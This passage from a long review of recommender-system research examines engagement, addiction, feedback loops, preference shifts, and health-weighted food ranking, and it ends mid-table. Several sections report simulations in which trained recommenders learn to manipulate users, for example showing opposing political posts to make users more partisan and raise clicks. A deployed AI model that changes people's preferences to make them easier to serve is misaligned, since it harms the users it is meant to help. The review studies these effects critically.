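More knowledge about users might seem to solve the problem, but Gorman and Armstrong argue that it depends on what the system knows. In their simulation, a recommender picks one video a day from 1,000 candidates and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that relate to the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that relate to her irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers. The probability that she finishes the video is

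exp(−*d*² − *t*²),

where *d* is the distance between the video and her preferences and *t* is the distance between its tricks and the ones that work on her. Her own reward is 10 − 100*d*², so the tricks add nothing to it, and doing something else instead is worth 0.

The user finished about 77% of the videos chosen by a recommender with full information about her, but her average reward was about −2.4. With an "aligned" recommender, which always chose the video that best matched her preferences, she finished only about 46%, but her reward was about +3. Recommenders that started with partial information moved toward the fully informed recommender's results as they learned. The one that started with only her preferences was the least harmful at first and got worse as it learned her weaknesses, while the one that started with only her weaknesses exploited them at first and became less harmful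 as it learned her preferences.

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that information about people's irrationalities is more dangerous for a system to have than information about their values. Their simulation illustrates this claim more than it tests it. The formula gives preferences and tricks equal influence over watching, but the reward counts only preferences as a benefit, so a system that has information only about the tricks will necessarily serve the user worse at the start. Whether she loses anything also depends on the value the paper assigns to her alternatives. The comparison between the all-knowing system and the aligned one is more informative because both had perfect information about her preferences, so the difference of more than 5 units came entirely from their objectives.

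### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) tested whether Twitter's personalised feed gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each person's feed. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Following an account is more deliberate than lingering on a tweet, so comparing the two sets helps to separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of people's own choices.

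Participants then rated all of these tweets, mixed together in random order, on questions that included whether they wanted to see tweets like this one when they used Twitter. On that question, they rated tweets from the personalised feed 0.06 standard deviations higher than tweets from the chronological feed. This is a very small difference, since social scientists conventionally call even 0.2 small. They rated political tweets from the personalised feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those from the chronological feed.

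Tweets in the personalised feed also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 for political tweets. They contained more animosity toward the reader's political opponents, and readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards. Readers also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but slightly happier. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranking would make people happier and less angry, because they reasoned that a company that tests its feeds for user retention would favour pleasant ones.

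Twitter had already found in its own randomised experiments that people spend more time on the platform with the personalised feed than with the chronological one. Taken together, these results show that the personalised ranking raised engagement while barely improving people's ratings of what they saw, and that it lowered their ratings of political content. They do not show that it made users worse off overall, because each rating is a stated preference about one tweet and the average rating still rose slightly.

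The ranking also partly shapes the chronological feed used as the baseline, because people often follow accounts it showed them and writers may learn to produce what it promotes. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and they rated the tweets at a single point in time. For evidence on lasting effects, Milli and colleagues cite experiments that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for weeks or months and found no significant effect on hostility between political camps.

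In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a broader standard than ratings of single posts. They compared the basic values expressed by posts in the feeds of 715 American users with the values those users said they held, and they attribute the mismatch to tensions in users' own engagement. If they are right, a ranking can follow engagement faithfully and still conflict with a user's values.

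### Why people stay

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a randomised experiment on whether people use social media more than they want to, which the audit of Twitter can't show. The experiment ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. One intervention temporarily paid participants to use social media less. The other let them set limits on their future screen time.

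Participants who had received the payments still used social media less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is habit-forming. The option to set limits also reduced use substantially. Someone who will use social media only as much as she plans to has no reason to limit herself, so this is good evidence of self-control problems. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by the same three economists, attributes about a third of social media use to addiction.

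A third is a large share, but people could still be better off with social media than without it. In the table above, a third of the videos are unwanted when moreishness is 1/2. The woman then loses half of what the feed could have given her but still comes out ahead by 1 unit. These numbers are only illustrative, since Allcott and colleagues used a different model and the values of *v* and *W* are invented. The experiment also didn't vary how the platforms ranked their content, so the same self-control problems could exist with a chronological feed.

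Allcott and colleagues also found evidence that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay little attention to how habits form. That could explain how something like feed B survives. Suppose the woman believes the feed's moreishness is 1/2 when it is really 0.8. She expects to gain 1 unit from each visit, but she watches twice as many videos as planned and loses 2. If she never notices the pattern, she will make the same mistake every evening.

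Someone who understands her own behaviour perfectly may also stay on a platform because everyone else does. Economists usually measure what a platform is worth to a user by how much she would have to be paid to give it up, assuming that other people keep using it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) objects that this measure ignores the harm a popular product can do to people who don't use it, for instance by excluding them socially.

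Suppose a student who uses the platform is 10 dollars a month worse off than she would be if it didn't exist. If she alone stayed off it, she would be 60 dollars a month worse off than if it didn't exist, because she would miss everything her friends arrange there. She would therefore need 50 dollars a month to quit on her own, and the standard measure counts that amount as the platform's benefit to her. But she would pay 10 dollars a month to make the platform disappear for everyone.

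Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments, with real money at stake, to measure how much college students value TikTok and Instagram. The standard measure was positive for both platforms, but the value became negative once they accounted for the harm to non-users. They call this a product market trap, in which active users of a platform would prefer it not to exist. In the Kleinberg model, the platform lowers *W*, the value of doing something else, so people keep visiting even though they were better off before it arrived.

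These results concern the effects of a platform existing at all, so a better ranking might not change them. Even a feed of only excellent posts would leave non-users out. The results also come from students, who may depend on these apps for their social lives more than other people do. Exclusion is hardly a problem for the dinner app, because the woman's friends are unlikely to leave her out for cooking at home.

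### Where personalised ranking helps

Field experiments in online shopping have had more favourable results. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, studied a large online retailer that randomly gave some customers personalised rankings and others a list based on bestsellers. Customers with personalised rankings searched and bought more. The researchers suspected the retailer might use personalisation to steer people toward profitable products, and used a model of search and ranking to infer its objective from its behaviour. The algorithm put some weight on profitability, but personalisation still substantially increased consumer surplus, the value customers get from their purchases beyond what they pay.

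*Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2020) estimated from an earlier field experiment that a retailer's recommendations created a surplus of $56,631, or 3.8% of total sales. Two thirds went to the retailer as additional revenue, and one third went to customers, who paid lower prices. Recommendations also replaced some of the pages customers would have viewed while searching.

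The finding on consumer surplus relies on an assumption that Kleinberg and colleagues reject for social media. Economists normally estimate consumer surplus from revealed preferences, meaning they infer what people want from what they choose. By this method, every extra burger the woman ordered through her dinner app would count as a gain, even the ones she regretted. This objection applies less to the lower prices that Wan and colleagues report, although a discount on something she regrets buying isn't much of a benefit.

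*Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) measures welfare directly, by paying participants according to how well a product matches them, rather than inferring it from their choices. In its online experiment, average ratings raised earnings when all consumers ranked the products the same way. When tastes differed, the ratings left average earnings unchanged but shifted money toward the type of consumer whose favourites did well early on. Filtering ratings by consumer type restored the benefit, as did algorithmic recommendations. Personalisation can therefore help when people want different things and know what they want.

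The retail results are believable largely because of how people shop. Buying a lamp online takes some deliberation, so the customer has a chance to resist an impulse. The company also learns more from a purchase than from a view, since a customer who pays 80 dollars for a lamp presumably expects at least 80 dollars' worth of value from it. She can stop shopping once she has found one, and if she buys none, her friends' lamps don't make her life worse. On a free video feed, the next video starts automatically, and the company learns only that she watched. A social network may also make people worse off if they stay away while their friends use it.

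Kleinberg and colleagues express part of this contrast as a guarantee. Suppose that no content has a moreishness above *a*, and that the value of all content lies within *b* of some typical value *v*. Then the most engaging feed gives the user at least as much welfare as the best possible feed minus

2*b* × (session length on the best feed) + *a*(*v* + *b*)/(1 − *a*).

With a typical value of 2, a best session of 2 items, and both *a* and *b* equal to 0.05, the best feed is worth about 2 units and the loss is at most about 0.3, so maximising engagement is a reasonable way to serve users. If moreishness can be as high as 1/2, the maximum loss exceeds 2 units, so the guarantee is useless.

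Dinner delivery falls between the lamp and the video feed. The woman has to place and pay for her burger order, which gives her some time to reconsider. But she often decides when she is tired and hungry, and neither the price nor the order log reflects the effect on her weight. An order may also be a better guide to one customer's interests than to another's. If someone wants a burger and has no second thoughts, ordering it is about as good a guide as buying a lamp.

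### Signals other than engagement

To find out whether its content is moreish, a company could add suggested breaks to its feed, as Kleinberg and colleagues propose. Users who still want more will carry on, but those who were just unable to stop will often leave. Many departures right after a break are therefore a sign of moreish content. Autoplay offers a similar test. If it lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

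Companies can track the number of visitors as well as the time they spend. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, people with better things to do may be leaving, and those who remain may be staying longer than they intended more often. Another warning sign, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, is that meaningful numbers of users regret their experience. But minimizing regret is a poor objective. As Kleinberg and colleagues note, a platform can eliminate regret by driving everyone away, and the best feed for a user may still include some videos she would rather have skipped.

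Researchers at Meta have proposed a recommender that learns mainly from return visits. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that people come back for a long time to a platform that is useful to them, whereas the pull of a merely gripping session soon fades. In their model, the rate at which a user visits at any moment is

*m* + the sum over past visits of (*a*₁*b*₁e^(−*b*₁*s*) + *a*₂*b*₂e^(−*b*₂*s*)),

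where *m* is her basic rate of visiting and *s* is the time since a given past visit. The term with *a*₁ is the impulsive pull of that visit, and the term with *a*₂ is the pull of its usefulness. Each *a* is the expected number of further visits that one visit triggers, and it depends on how well the content matched that side of the user. Each *b* determines how quickly the pull fades, with *b*₁ larger than *b*₂. If *b*₁ is 2 per day and *b*₂ is 0.1 per day, then after three days the impulsive pull has dropped to 0.2% of its initial strength, and the useful one is still at 74%.

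The two pulls fade at different speeds, so the timing of visits contains information about both. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a system with enough of this data can separate the two. It can then recommend whatever scores highest on usefulness. In experiments on synthetic data, this gave users much more utility than maximising engagement did.

Real users may not fit the assumption. Agarwal and colleagues state that they do not model long-term addictive behaviour, and the experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that habits affect how much people use social media. A habit brings people back for weeks whether or not the visits are worth it, and the recommender would wrongly count those visits as signs of usefulness. It would do the same with the student who checks Instagram every day because her friends organise everything there. Return visits are probably better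 evidence of usefulness than minutes watched, but they are still a form of engagement.

A more direct approach is to make no recommendation when one is unlikely to help. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* simulates 250 travellers who choose an outing after work each day, such as a restaurant, a gym or a museum. The welfare from an outing is its benefit to the traveller minus the cost of getting there. The simulated recommenders learn about the travellers for 59 days, and the study compares results on day 60.

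An ordinary recommender, which ranked places by signals such as popularity and proximity, left 39.7% of travellers worse off and 43.8% better off than their own choice would have. On average it raised welfare only slightly, from 0.052 to 0.089. The simulated travellers who always looked for the option with the highest expected benefit were worse off with it.

One alternative estimated how much a traveller would regret a suggestion compared with the best available outing, and withheld the suggestion if the estimate was too high. It made no suggestion on 45% of occasions, compared with 33% for the ordinary recommender. The share of travellers left worse off fell to 31.3%, the share better off rose to 51.8%, and average welfare rose to 0.242. Another version, which made a suggestion only if it was likely enough to be worth the trip, had similar results.

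A recommender with perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences reached 0.377, so the regret filter closed about half of the gap between the ordinary recommender and this upper bound. The article's figure of roughly two thirds isn't supported by its own table. Even the recommender with perfect knowledge left 27.8% worse off, partly because it didn't account for traffic congestion.

The regret filter worked best with a limit so high that it removed only the most regrettable suggestions. Stricter limits lowered welfare because they also removed good suggestions, leaving people to their own, often worse, choices.

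The comparison depends on artificial travellers whose welfare the researchers defined in advance. After every outing that followed a suggestion, the system also received a satisfaction score and the trip's cost. A dinner app using this method would need equivalent data, such as ratings that customers give the morning after a meal.

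## How feedback loops narrow recommendations and may change tastes

A recommender learns from behaviour that its own earlier recommendations helped to produce. This feedback loop can fill a customer's screen with burgers in two ways.

The woman with the dinner app has chosen six burgers and four salads, so the app estimates that she wants a burger 60% of the time. Suppose it offers only the burger on ten more evenings, and she takes it each time because she is hungry. Her record is now 16 burgers to 4 salads and the estimate is 80%, but her taste hasn't changed. If the app offered both dishes again, she would still choose the salad on four evenings in ten.

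Alternatively, ten burgers in a row may have changed her taste, so that she would now pick the burger on eight evenings in ten even when a salad is also on offer. This would be a preference shift, a change that recommendations cause in what a user wants. Such a shift is plausible, since Franklin and colleagues describe preference and behaviour as influencing each other and point out that behaviour often comes first.

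The log shows 16 to 4 in both cases, but the remedies differ. If only the estimate has changed, the app can correct it by keeping track of what it offered. An evening when the app showed only a burger is evidence about whether she prefers a burger to no order, but not about whether she prefers a burger to a salad. Counting only the evenings when she had both options brings the estimate back to 60%. If her taste has changed, the estimate is correct, and the designers have to decide whether to serve her old taste or her new one.

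The app could find out which of these happened by offering both dishes side by side for a while. With one customer, it would take about 42 evenings to distinguish someone who picks a dish 60% of the time from someone who picks it 80% of the time (with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change). With thousands of customers, a company could measure the average shift within days. Outside researchers can't easily run this test, so much of the research on preference shifts uses simulated users.

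### When liking feeds on itself

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) analyses the two effects separately. It uses "filter bubble" for a system's narrow selection of content and "echo chamber" for the way repeated exposure strengthens a user's interest or dislike.

In the model they simulate, a user has an interest *μ* in each item, which is positive if she likes it and negative if she doesn't. When the item appears, she clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*μ*)), so an interest of 0 means a 50% chance. A click raises her interest by a small step *δ*, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. The expected change each time the item appears is

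*δ* × (2/(1 + e^(−*μ*)) − 1).

If *δ* is positive, this expression has the same sign as *μ*, so mild likes and dislikes both tend to strengthen. A 60% chance of taking the burger corresponds to an interest of about 0.41. With a step of 0.01, her interest rises by an average of 0.002 per offer at first, and faster as it grows. If it followed this average path, she would reach 80% after about 260 offers. Someone who started at 40% would sink to 20% after the same number of offers.

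Jiang and colleagues call an interest degenerate if its distance from the starting point eventually exceeds every limit. The interest may come back afterwards if the degeneracy is weak, but not if it is strong. They prove that weak degeneracy requires only, roughly, some chance of a further rise whenever interest is above a certain threshold and some chance of a further fall whenever it is below. Strong degeneracy also requires steps of limited size and an average outward drift that doesn't fade at the extremes.

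The weak result is less alarming than it sounds because it also covers interests that correct themselves. Suppose the woman tires of burgers, so that each one she eats lowers her interest and each one she skips restores it. Her interest then keeps returning to the middle. It still counts as weakly degenerate because an extraordinary run of chance could push it arbitrarily far, though this might take far longer than a lifetime. In the paper's simulation, *δ* is drawn at random from between −0.01 and 0.01, so interest in about half the items corrects itself. The paper's statement that interest in every item runs off to infinity therefore holds only for the other half. Whether real tastes reinforce themselves or wear out has to be tested, and the answer probably differs between burgers and political videos.

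The choice of recommender affects how fast a user's interests move away from their starting point. Jiang and colleagues simulated systems that showed five items at a time from a pool of 100 for 5,000 rounds. A system that knew the user's current interests exactly and always showed the top five items shifted those interests faster than two standard learning algorithms that spent some rounds trying out uncertain items. A system that picked items at random shifted them most slowly. Better prediction therefore sped up the shift. Adding a little randomness to the system with exact knowledge also sped it up, because chance sometimes exposed the user to items whose appeal grew faster, but larger amounts of randomness slowed it down.

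The paper recommends continual random exploration and a catalogue that grows at a steady rate or faster. With a fixed catalogue, the system must keep showing at least one item indefinitely, whereas with a growing one it can limit how often it shows each item. Growing the catalogue would help a news site more than a dinner app, where fifty new burgers wouldn't add variety if the woman is becoming more interested in burgers in general.

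### Easier users instead of better predictions

Only one of these simulated systems gained anything from deliberately changing the user, and it always chose the items with the fastest-growing appeal. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning system will exploit such an opportunity. A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. Its users can change because individuals develop new interests or because the less predictable ones leave. For example, the dinner app's accuracy would go up if it drove away everyone with varied tastes.

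An incentive may exist without affecting what a system learns. A system trained only to get tonight's order right doesn't learn from the fact that tonight's burger makes next month's orders more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden and show that changing the training method can reveal it, even if the objective stays the same.

A game demonstrates this. In each round, a program chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always adds half a point to the program's score in the current round but takes a full point off its score in the next. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −½. A program that considers only the current round should still defect, and programs with ordinary short-sighted training almost always did.

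Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many copies of a program learn in parallel and the worst fifth are periodically replaced with copies of the best fifth. Many of these programs learned to cooperate, although each was still trained only on its current reward. Copies that happened to cooperate had better scores at selection time, so they were copied more often. Selection had in effect added an incentive to increase future rewards, which was absent from each program's own training.

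A company could also narrow its customers' tastes without intending to and without any special algorithm. Suppose engineers test twenty versions of a dinner recommender, each designed only to predict tonight's order, and keep the one with the most orders after three months. If one version happens to make customers' tastes narrower and more predictable, it may well be the one they keep.

Making a program short-sighted can fail even without selection. Krueger and colleagues also trained a program with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, and set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, it still cooperated 80–90% of the time. The program usually repeated its last action, so most of its cooperative rounds followed other cooperative rounds and brought high rewards. It credited those rewards to the current action, although they came from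 the previous one.

In a toy news recommender, population-based training made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The researchers had built these shifts into the environment, since showing an article always increased interest in its topic, so the experiment shows only that the training method can amplify them. The researchers also tried rotating the programs among copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the simple tests but failed in the news recommender.

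### Why planning ahead makes it worse

Engineers train some recommenders to plan ahead using reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise the total reward over a series of actions. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) describe two ways a recommendation can lead to later clicks. The intended way is that the system shows a post that suits the user and he clicks on it. The other is that the post changes his opinions, and the changed opinions lead to more clicks later. They say that a system exploits "user tampering" if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation than it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on opinions.

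One simulation has five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and three sources of political posts. The strongly left-wing user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes him more partisan, so he clicks on a larger share of left-wing posts, up to 75%.

Suppose eight right-wing posts are enough to raise his chance of clicking on a left-wing post from 40% to 75%. (The percentages are from the paper, but the number of posts is invented.) If the system recommends 30 posts and all of them are left-wing, the expected number of clicks is 30 × 0.4 = 12. If the first eight are right-wing and the rest are left-wing, it is 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3. A system that considers only the next post would never start with right-wing ones, because he has a 10% chance of clicking on them instead of 40%. With 14 posts, provoking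 him still brings fewer clicks, 5.3 instead of 5.6. From 15 posts onwards it brings more, and the advantage grows with every further post, so a system that plans further ahead has a stronger incentive to change the user.

The simulated system learned this strategy using Q-learning, with 30 recommendations per user. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side a user was on. It then showed left-wing users mainly right-wing content in the second quarter and left-wing content in the second half, and did the reverse for right-wing users. It left the centrist alone because it could not shift his opinions. It also used the strategy on four users who were not part of its training.

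The gain was small, however. A crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more concerning, because training kept producing the manipulative strategy even though a mostly harmless one worked about as well. It is also somewhat reassuring, because a company that ruled out manipulative strategies might lose little. The simulated users were much simpler than real people, and the opposing posts polarised them because the researchers had programmed that response, based on research about social media.

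### Estimating and penalising the shift

A company could try to predict how a new recommender would change people before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a method with three steps:

1. Train a neural network on past records of what users saw and what they chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences, and an assumed rule for how people choose turns those preferences into predicted choices. Engineers can check the predictions against the real ones.
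2. Let the new recommender interact with the simulated users, and observe where their preferences go.
3. Compare the result with changes that seem safe, and penalise the recommender for departing from them.

Carroll and colleagues use two standards of safety: the preferences a user started with, and the preferences she would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. They calculate the value of each item she picks under her current preferences and under each standard. A system that has changed her tastes a great deal can score well by her current preferences and badly by both standards.

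They tested this on simulated users who gradually adopt whatever preferences are easier to satisfy. The table gives the average total over a session. The short-sighted systems maximise immediate reward, and the long-horizon systems use reinforcement learning.

| System | Value by the user's current tastes | Value by her starting tastes | Value by her "natural" tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
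| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system without a penalty had the most engaged users, but the items they chose would have been worth nothing to them under their original tastes. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction, but less far, so limiting how far a system looks ahead reduces the problem without removing it.

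With the penalty, the long-horizon system had the highest sum, which isn't surprising because it was trained to maximise that sum. But engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30%. The paper calls this a slight loss, though a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree.

These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users' preferences change. When Carroll and colleagues used the neural network's estimates instead, the penalised system still scored much higher than the long-horizon system trained without a penalty. But the network overestimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36, so an engineer using these estimates would have badly underestimated how harmful that system was.

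The standards of safety are also debatable. A random recommender influences tastes too. On a delivery app where most dishes are unhealthy, it would mainly show junk food, and the tastes it produced would count as natural. Penalising every departure from a user's starting tastes would count against an app that helps someone learn to like lentils, even when she has asked for that help. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method will flag some harmless changes, and they combine the two standards partly because they don't fully trust either.

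All four papers, by Jiang, Krueger, Kasirzadeh, Carroll and their respective co-authors, tested their ideas only on simulated users, with rules the researchers wrote for how recommendations change those users. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate. The papers show that ordinary training methods can find and exploit such effects where they exist, but simulations can't show how strong the effects are in people.

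### A campaign that the recommender remembered

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) provides evidence of the loop from a randomised field experiment on a real platform. It examines a temporary content moderation campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed how people behaved while it ran, and the recommender learned from that behaviour. The recommender then changed how much space it gave different categories of content in people's feeds, and engagement remained changed after the campaign ended. The study calls this a backfire because the campaign made the platform more engaging.

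This resembles the record of 16 to 4, with a campaign in place of the ten evenings of burgers. The study uses evidence including changes in feeds, conversion rates and differences between users to distinguish the recommender's adaptation from persuasion or the appeal of novelty. It also suggests that a platform could use the same mechanism constructively, by briefly promoting something unfamiliar to discover tastes that its records don't yet show. For example, the dinner app could put a lentil curry at the top for a week to learn who likes it.

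Companies can also test for changes in taste. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) analyses an experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025, in which a control group kept the old recommender while others received a series of routine improvements. The analysis uses records of what Netflix recommended and what people played. These records alone can't separate a change in taste from a change in what was on the screen. But if a company showed both groups the same screen at the end of such an experiment, any remaining difference in what they chose would be good evidence that tastes had changed.

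### Harmful content and the people who see it

The most serious concern about feedback loops is that when someone lingers on a distressing post, the feed shows them more. Investigators often check for this by setting up test accounts that show an interest in a topic and recording what the platform recommends. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, an investigation with the campaign group Reset, found that Instagram recommended accounts full of images of severely underweight women to users who showed an interest in getting thin. Many of those accounts openly promoted anorexia or bulimia, and some listed goal weights as low as 77 pounds (35 kg).

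A test account has no tastes, so it can show only how the system's estimate of a user's tastes responds to behaviour. That is often enough, because people can object to a platform recommending pro-anorexia accounts without proving that the recommendations change users' preferences. But a test account can't show how many real people behave as it does, or how the content affects them. Audits of YouTube had a related weakness. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (2022) found that most of them ignored personalisation, and many followed recommendations at random from a chosen starting video. Only two of the most recent studies had used browser plug-ins to follow real users.

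Internal research at Meta, which owns Instagram, did examine real users. *Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens*, published in October 2025, described an internal document that Reuters had seen. According to the Deccan Chronicle's version of the story, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Researchers then took a sample of the posts these teenagers had seen over three months and counted those that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, explicitly judged body types, or concerned disordered eating or negative body image.

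For the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, such posts made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others, as tech360.tv also reported. According to the Taiwanese news site cnyes, posts that Meta classed as mature themes, risky behaviour, or violence and suffering made up 27% of what the most negatively affected teenagers saw, almost twice the share for their peers.

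The researchers stressed that these are correlations. Some of the teenagers may have searched for such posts because they already felt bad about their bodies. The recommender may have mistakenly counted a pause over an upsetting picture as interest and supplied more. The posts may also have changed the teenagers, making them feel worse and so more likely to look at the next one. All three could be true of the same teenager. Still, the most vulnerable users were seeing about three times as much of this content, and Instagram's system did not prevent it.

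### Small effects on political opinions

Researchers have studied political content on YouTube more rigorously, and most of their findings are reassuring. In *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, the journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2024) reports on an experiment by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues. They used "counterfactual bots", programs that stand in for real users but follow YouTube's recommendations instead of the users' own choices. Manoel Ribeiro, one of the researchers, said that people who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they typically do. This suggests that people's own choices do more than the recommender to keep them watching radical videos. But the comparison starts from people's existing habits, so it can't rule out that earlier recommendations helped form them.

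*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with nearly 9,000 participants, that directly tested whether recommendations change opinions. The researchers built a video site that looked like YouTube. Some participants saw balanced recommendations, in which two of every four videos leaned the same way as the one they were watching. Others saw slanted recommendations, in which three of every four did. Participants chose what to watch and then answered questions about their political views. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes.

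This is strong evidence that an afternoon of slanted recommendations does not make people extreme, but weaker evidence about years of use, because participants watched for an average of 23 minutes. In Jiang and colleagues' model, the woman's taste for burgers changes noticeably only after hundreds of offers, so a session of that length would show almost no change even if the model were right. Longer studies, such as the Facebook and Instagram experiments that Milli and colleagues cite, also give little support to the fear of polarisation.

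How hostile content is may matter more than its political slant. In a Science Media Centre Spain comment on an experiment with X feeds during the 2024 American election, an expert argues that changing the political views people see often has little effect, whereas changing how much hostility they see has a measurable one. The expert also warns that the experiment took place in the most heated phase of the campaign and measured only short-term effects.

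### What an average can hide

A recommender can seriously harm a small share of its users even if its average effect is near zero. Suppose a platform has 100 million users, and its recommender makes 1% of them, a million people, worse off by one standard deviation, which is a large effect. If it has no effect on the rest, the average effect is 0.01 standard deviations. An experiment that split 9,000 people into two equal groups would have at least an 80% chance of detecting an average effect only if it were about 0.06 standard deviations or larger. Detecting an effect of 0.01 with the same reliability would take about 314,000 people.

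Comparing the spread of the results instead of the average wouldn't help much, because the harmed minority would increase the variance in their group by about 1%, and the margin of error on that comparison is about 6% with 9,000 participants. An average near zero could also result from gains for some users cancelling out losses for others.

One would also expect the same null result if the recommender harmed nobody. The YouTube experiments don't rule out a harmed minority, but they provide no evidence that one exists. They also measured political attitudes, which have little to do with body image or self-harm.

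Experiments could be much smaller if they studied only the people most likely to be at risk. About 19% of the teenagers in Meta's survey often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. If the harmed 1% all belonged to a group of that size, the average effect within the group would be about 0.05 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 12,000 participants instead of 314,000. It would be wrong to show vulnerable teenagers more of this content to measure the damage, but a platform could reduce it for a randomly chosen half of them and see whether they felt better than the rest.

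## Healthier ranking and nudges in food recommenders

A food app can correct its recommendations more easily than Instagram can, because it can compute a health score for every dish before anyone sees it. Its designers can use that score to reorder the list, or they can keep the order and change what appears beside each dish, such as a label, an explanation or a better photograph.

### Trading liking for health

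Re-ranking is the most direct correction. The recommender predicts how much the user will like each dish, as before, and the app then sorts the dishes by

score = (1 − *w*) × predicted liking + *w* × health,

where liking and health both run from 0 to 1 and *w* is a weight that the designers choose. A weight of 0 keeps the original order, and a weight of 1 ranks by health alone.

The woman with the dinner app gave her burger five stars and her salad four, so suppose the predicted liking is 1.0 for the burger and 0.8 for the salad. Suppose also that their health scores are 0.2 and 0.9. The burger's score is then 1 − 0.8*w*, and the salad's is 0.8 + 0.1*w*. The salad takes first place once *w* exceeds 2/9, or about 0.22. More generally, the healthier dish wins once *w* exceeds

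liking gap / (liking gap + health gap),

which here is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7).

Another customer might like the burger as much as she does but the salad only half as much, at 0.4. His threshold is 0.6 / 1.3, or about 0.46. With *w* set at 0.3, she would see the salad first and he would still see the burger first. A single weight therefore overrides weak preferences before strong ones, which is an advantage. But it gives the least help to people with the strongest taste for rich food, some of whom may have the most to gain from a change.

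When the designers choose *w*, they decide how many points of liking one point of health is worth. That rate is *w*/(1 − *w*), so a point of health counts as much as one point of liking at *w* = 0.5, and as much as two sevenths of a point at *w* = 2/9. Nutrition science can't determine this rate, because it expresses a judgement about how much enjoyment a person should give up for her health.

The designers also decide how to scale the health score. If every dish on a menu scores between 0.4 and 0.6, stretching that range to run from 0 to 1 makes the health gaps between dishes five times as large. The same *w* then moves many more dishes.

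For any one pair of dishes, a small change in the weight can reverse the ranking. If the app has room for only one dish and the weight is just below 2/9, it shows the woman her burger every evening, and she orders on 60 evenings out of 100. If the weight is just above 2/9, the app always shows her the salad, and she orders on only 40. The company loses a third of her orders, and she may buy her burger somewhere else on the 60 evenings when she doesn't order the salad. A longer list that includes both dishes would lose fewer orders but change her dinner less often.

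### A test on old ratings

In *The Cholesterol Factor*, Starke, Trattner and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy a recipe site would lose by re-ranking recipes to favor healthier ones. They used 1,031 recipes from Allrecipes and 50,681 ratings from users who had each rated at least 20 recipes. Following Norwegian guidelines for people with high cholesterol, they scored each recipe from −5 to 5 on each of fat, saturated fat and sugar, for a total between −15 and 15, where higher is healthier. They multiplied this total by a weight and added the result to the recipe's predicted star rating.

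That weight differs from the *w* in the formula above because the star and health scales differ in length. If we divide the stars by five, as in the burger example, and rescale the health score to run from 0 to 1, a weight of 0.1 becomes a *w* of 3 / (5 + 3), or about 0.38. The table includes this conversion.

| Weight in the study | Equivalent *w* | Recommended recipes that users had rated 4 or 5 | Average health score (−15 to 15) |
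|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97.0% | −0.16 |
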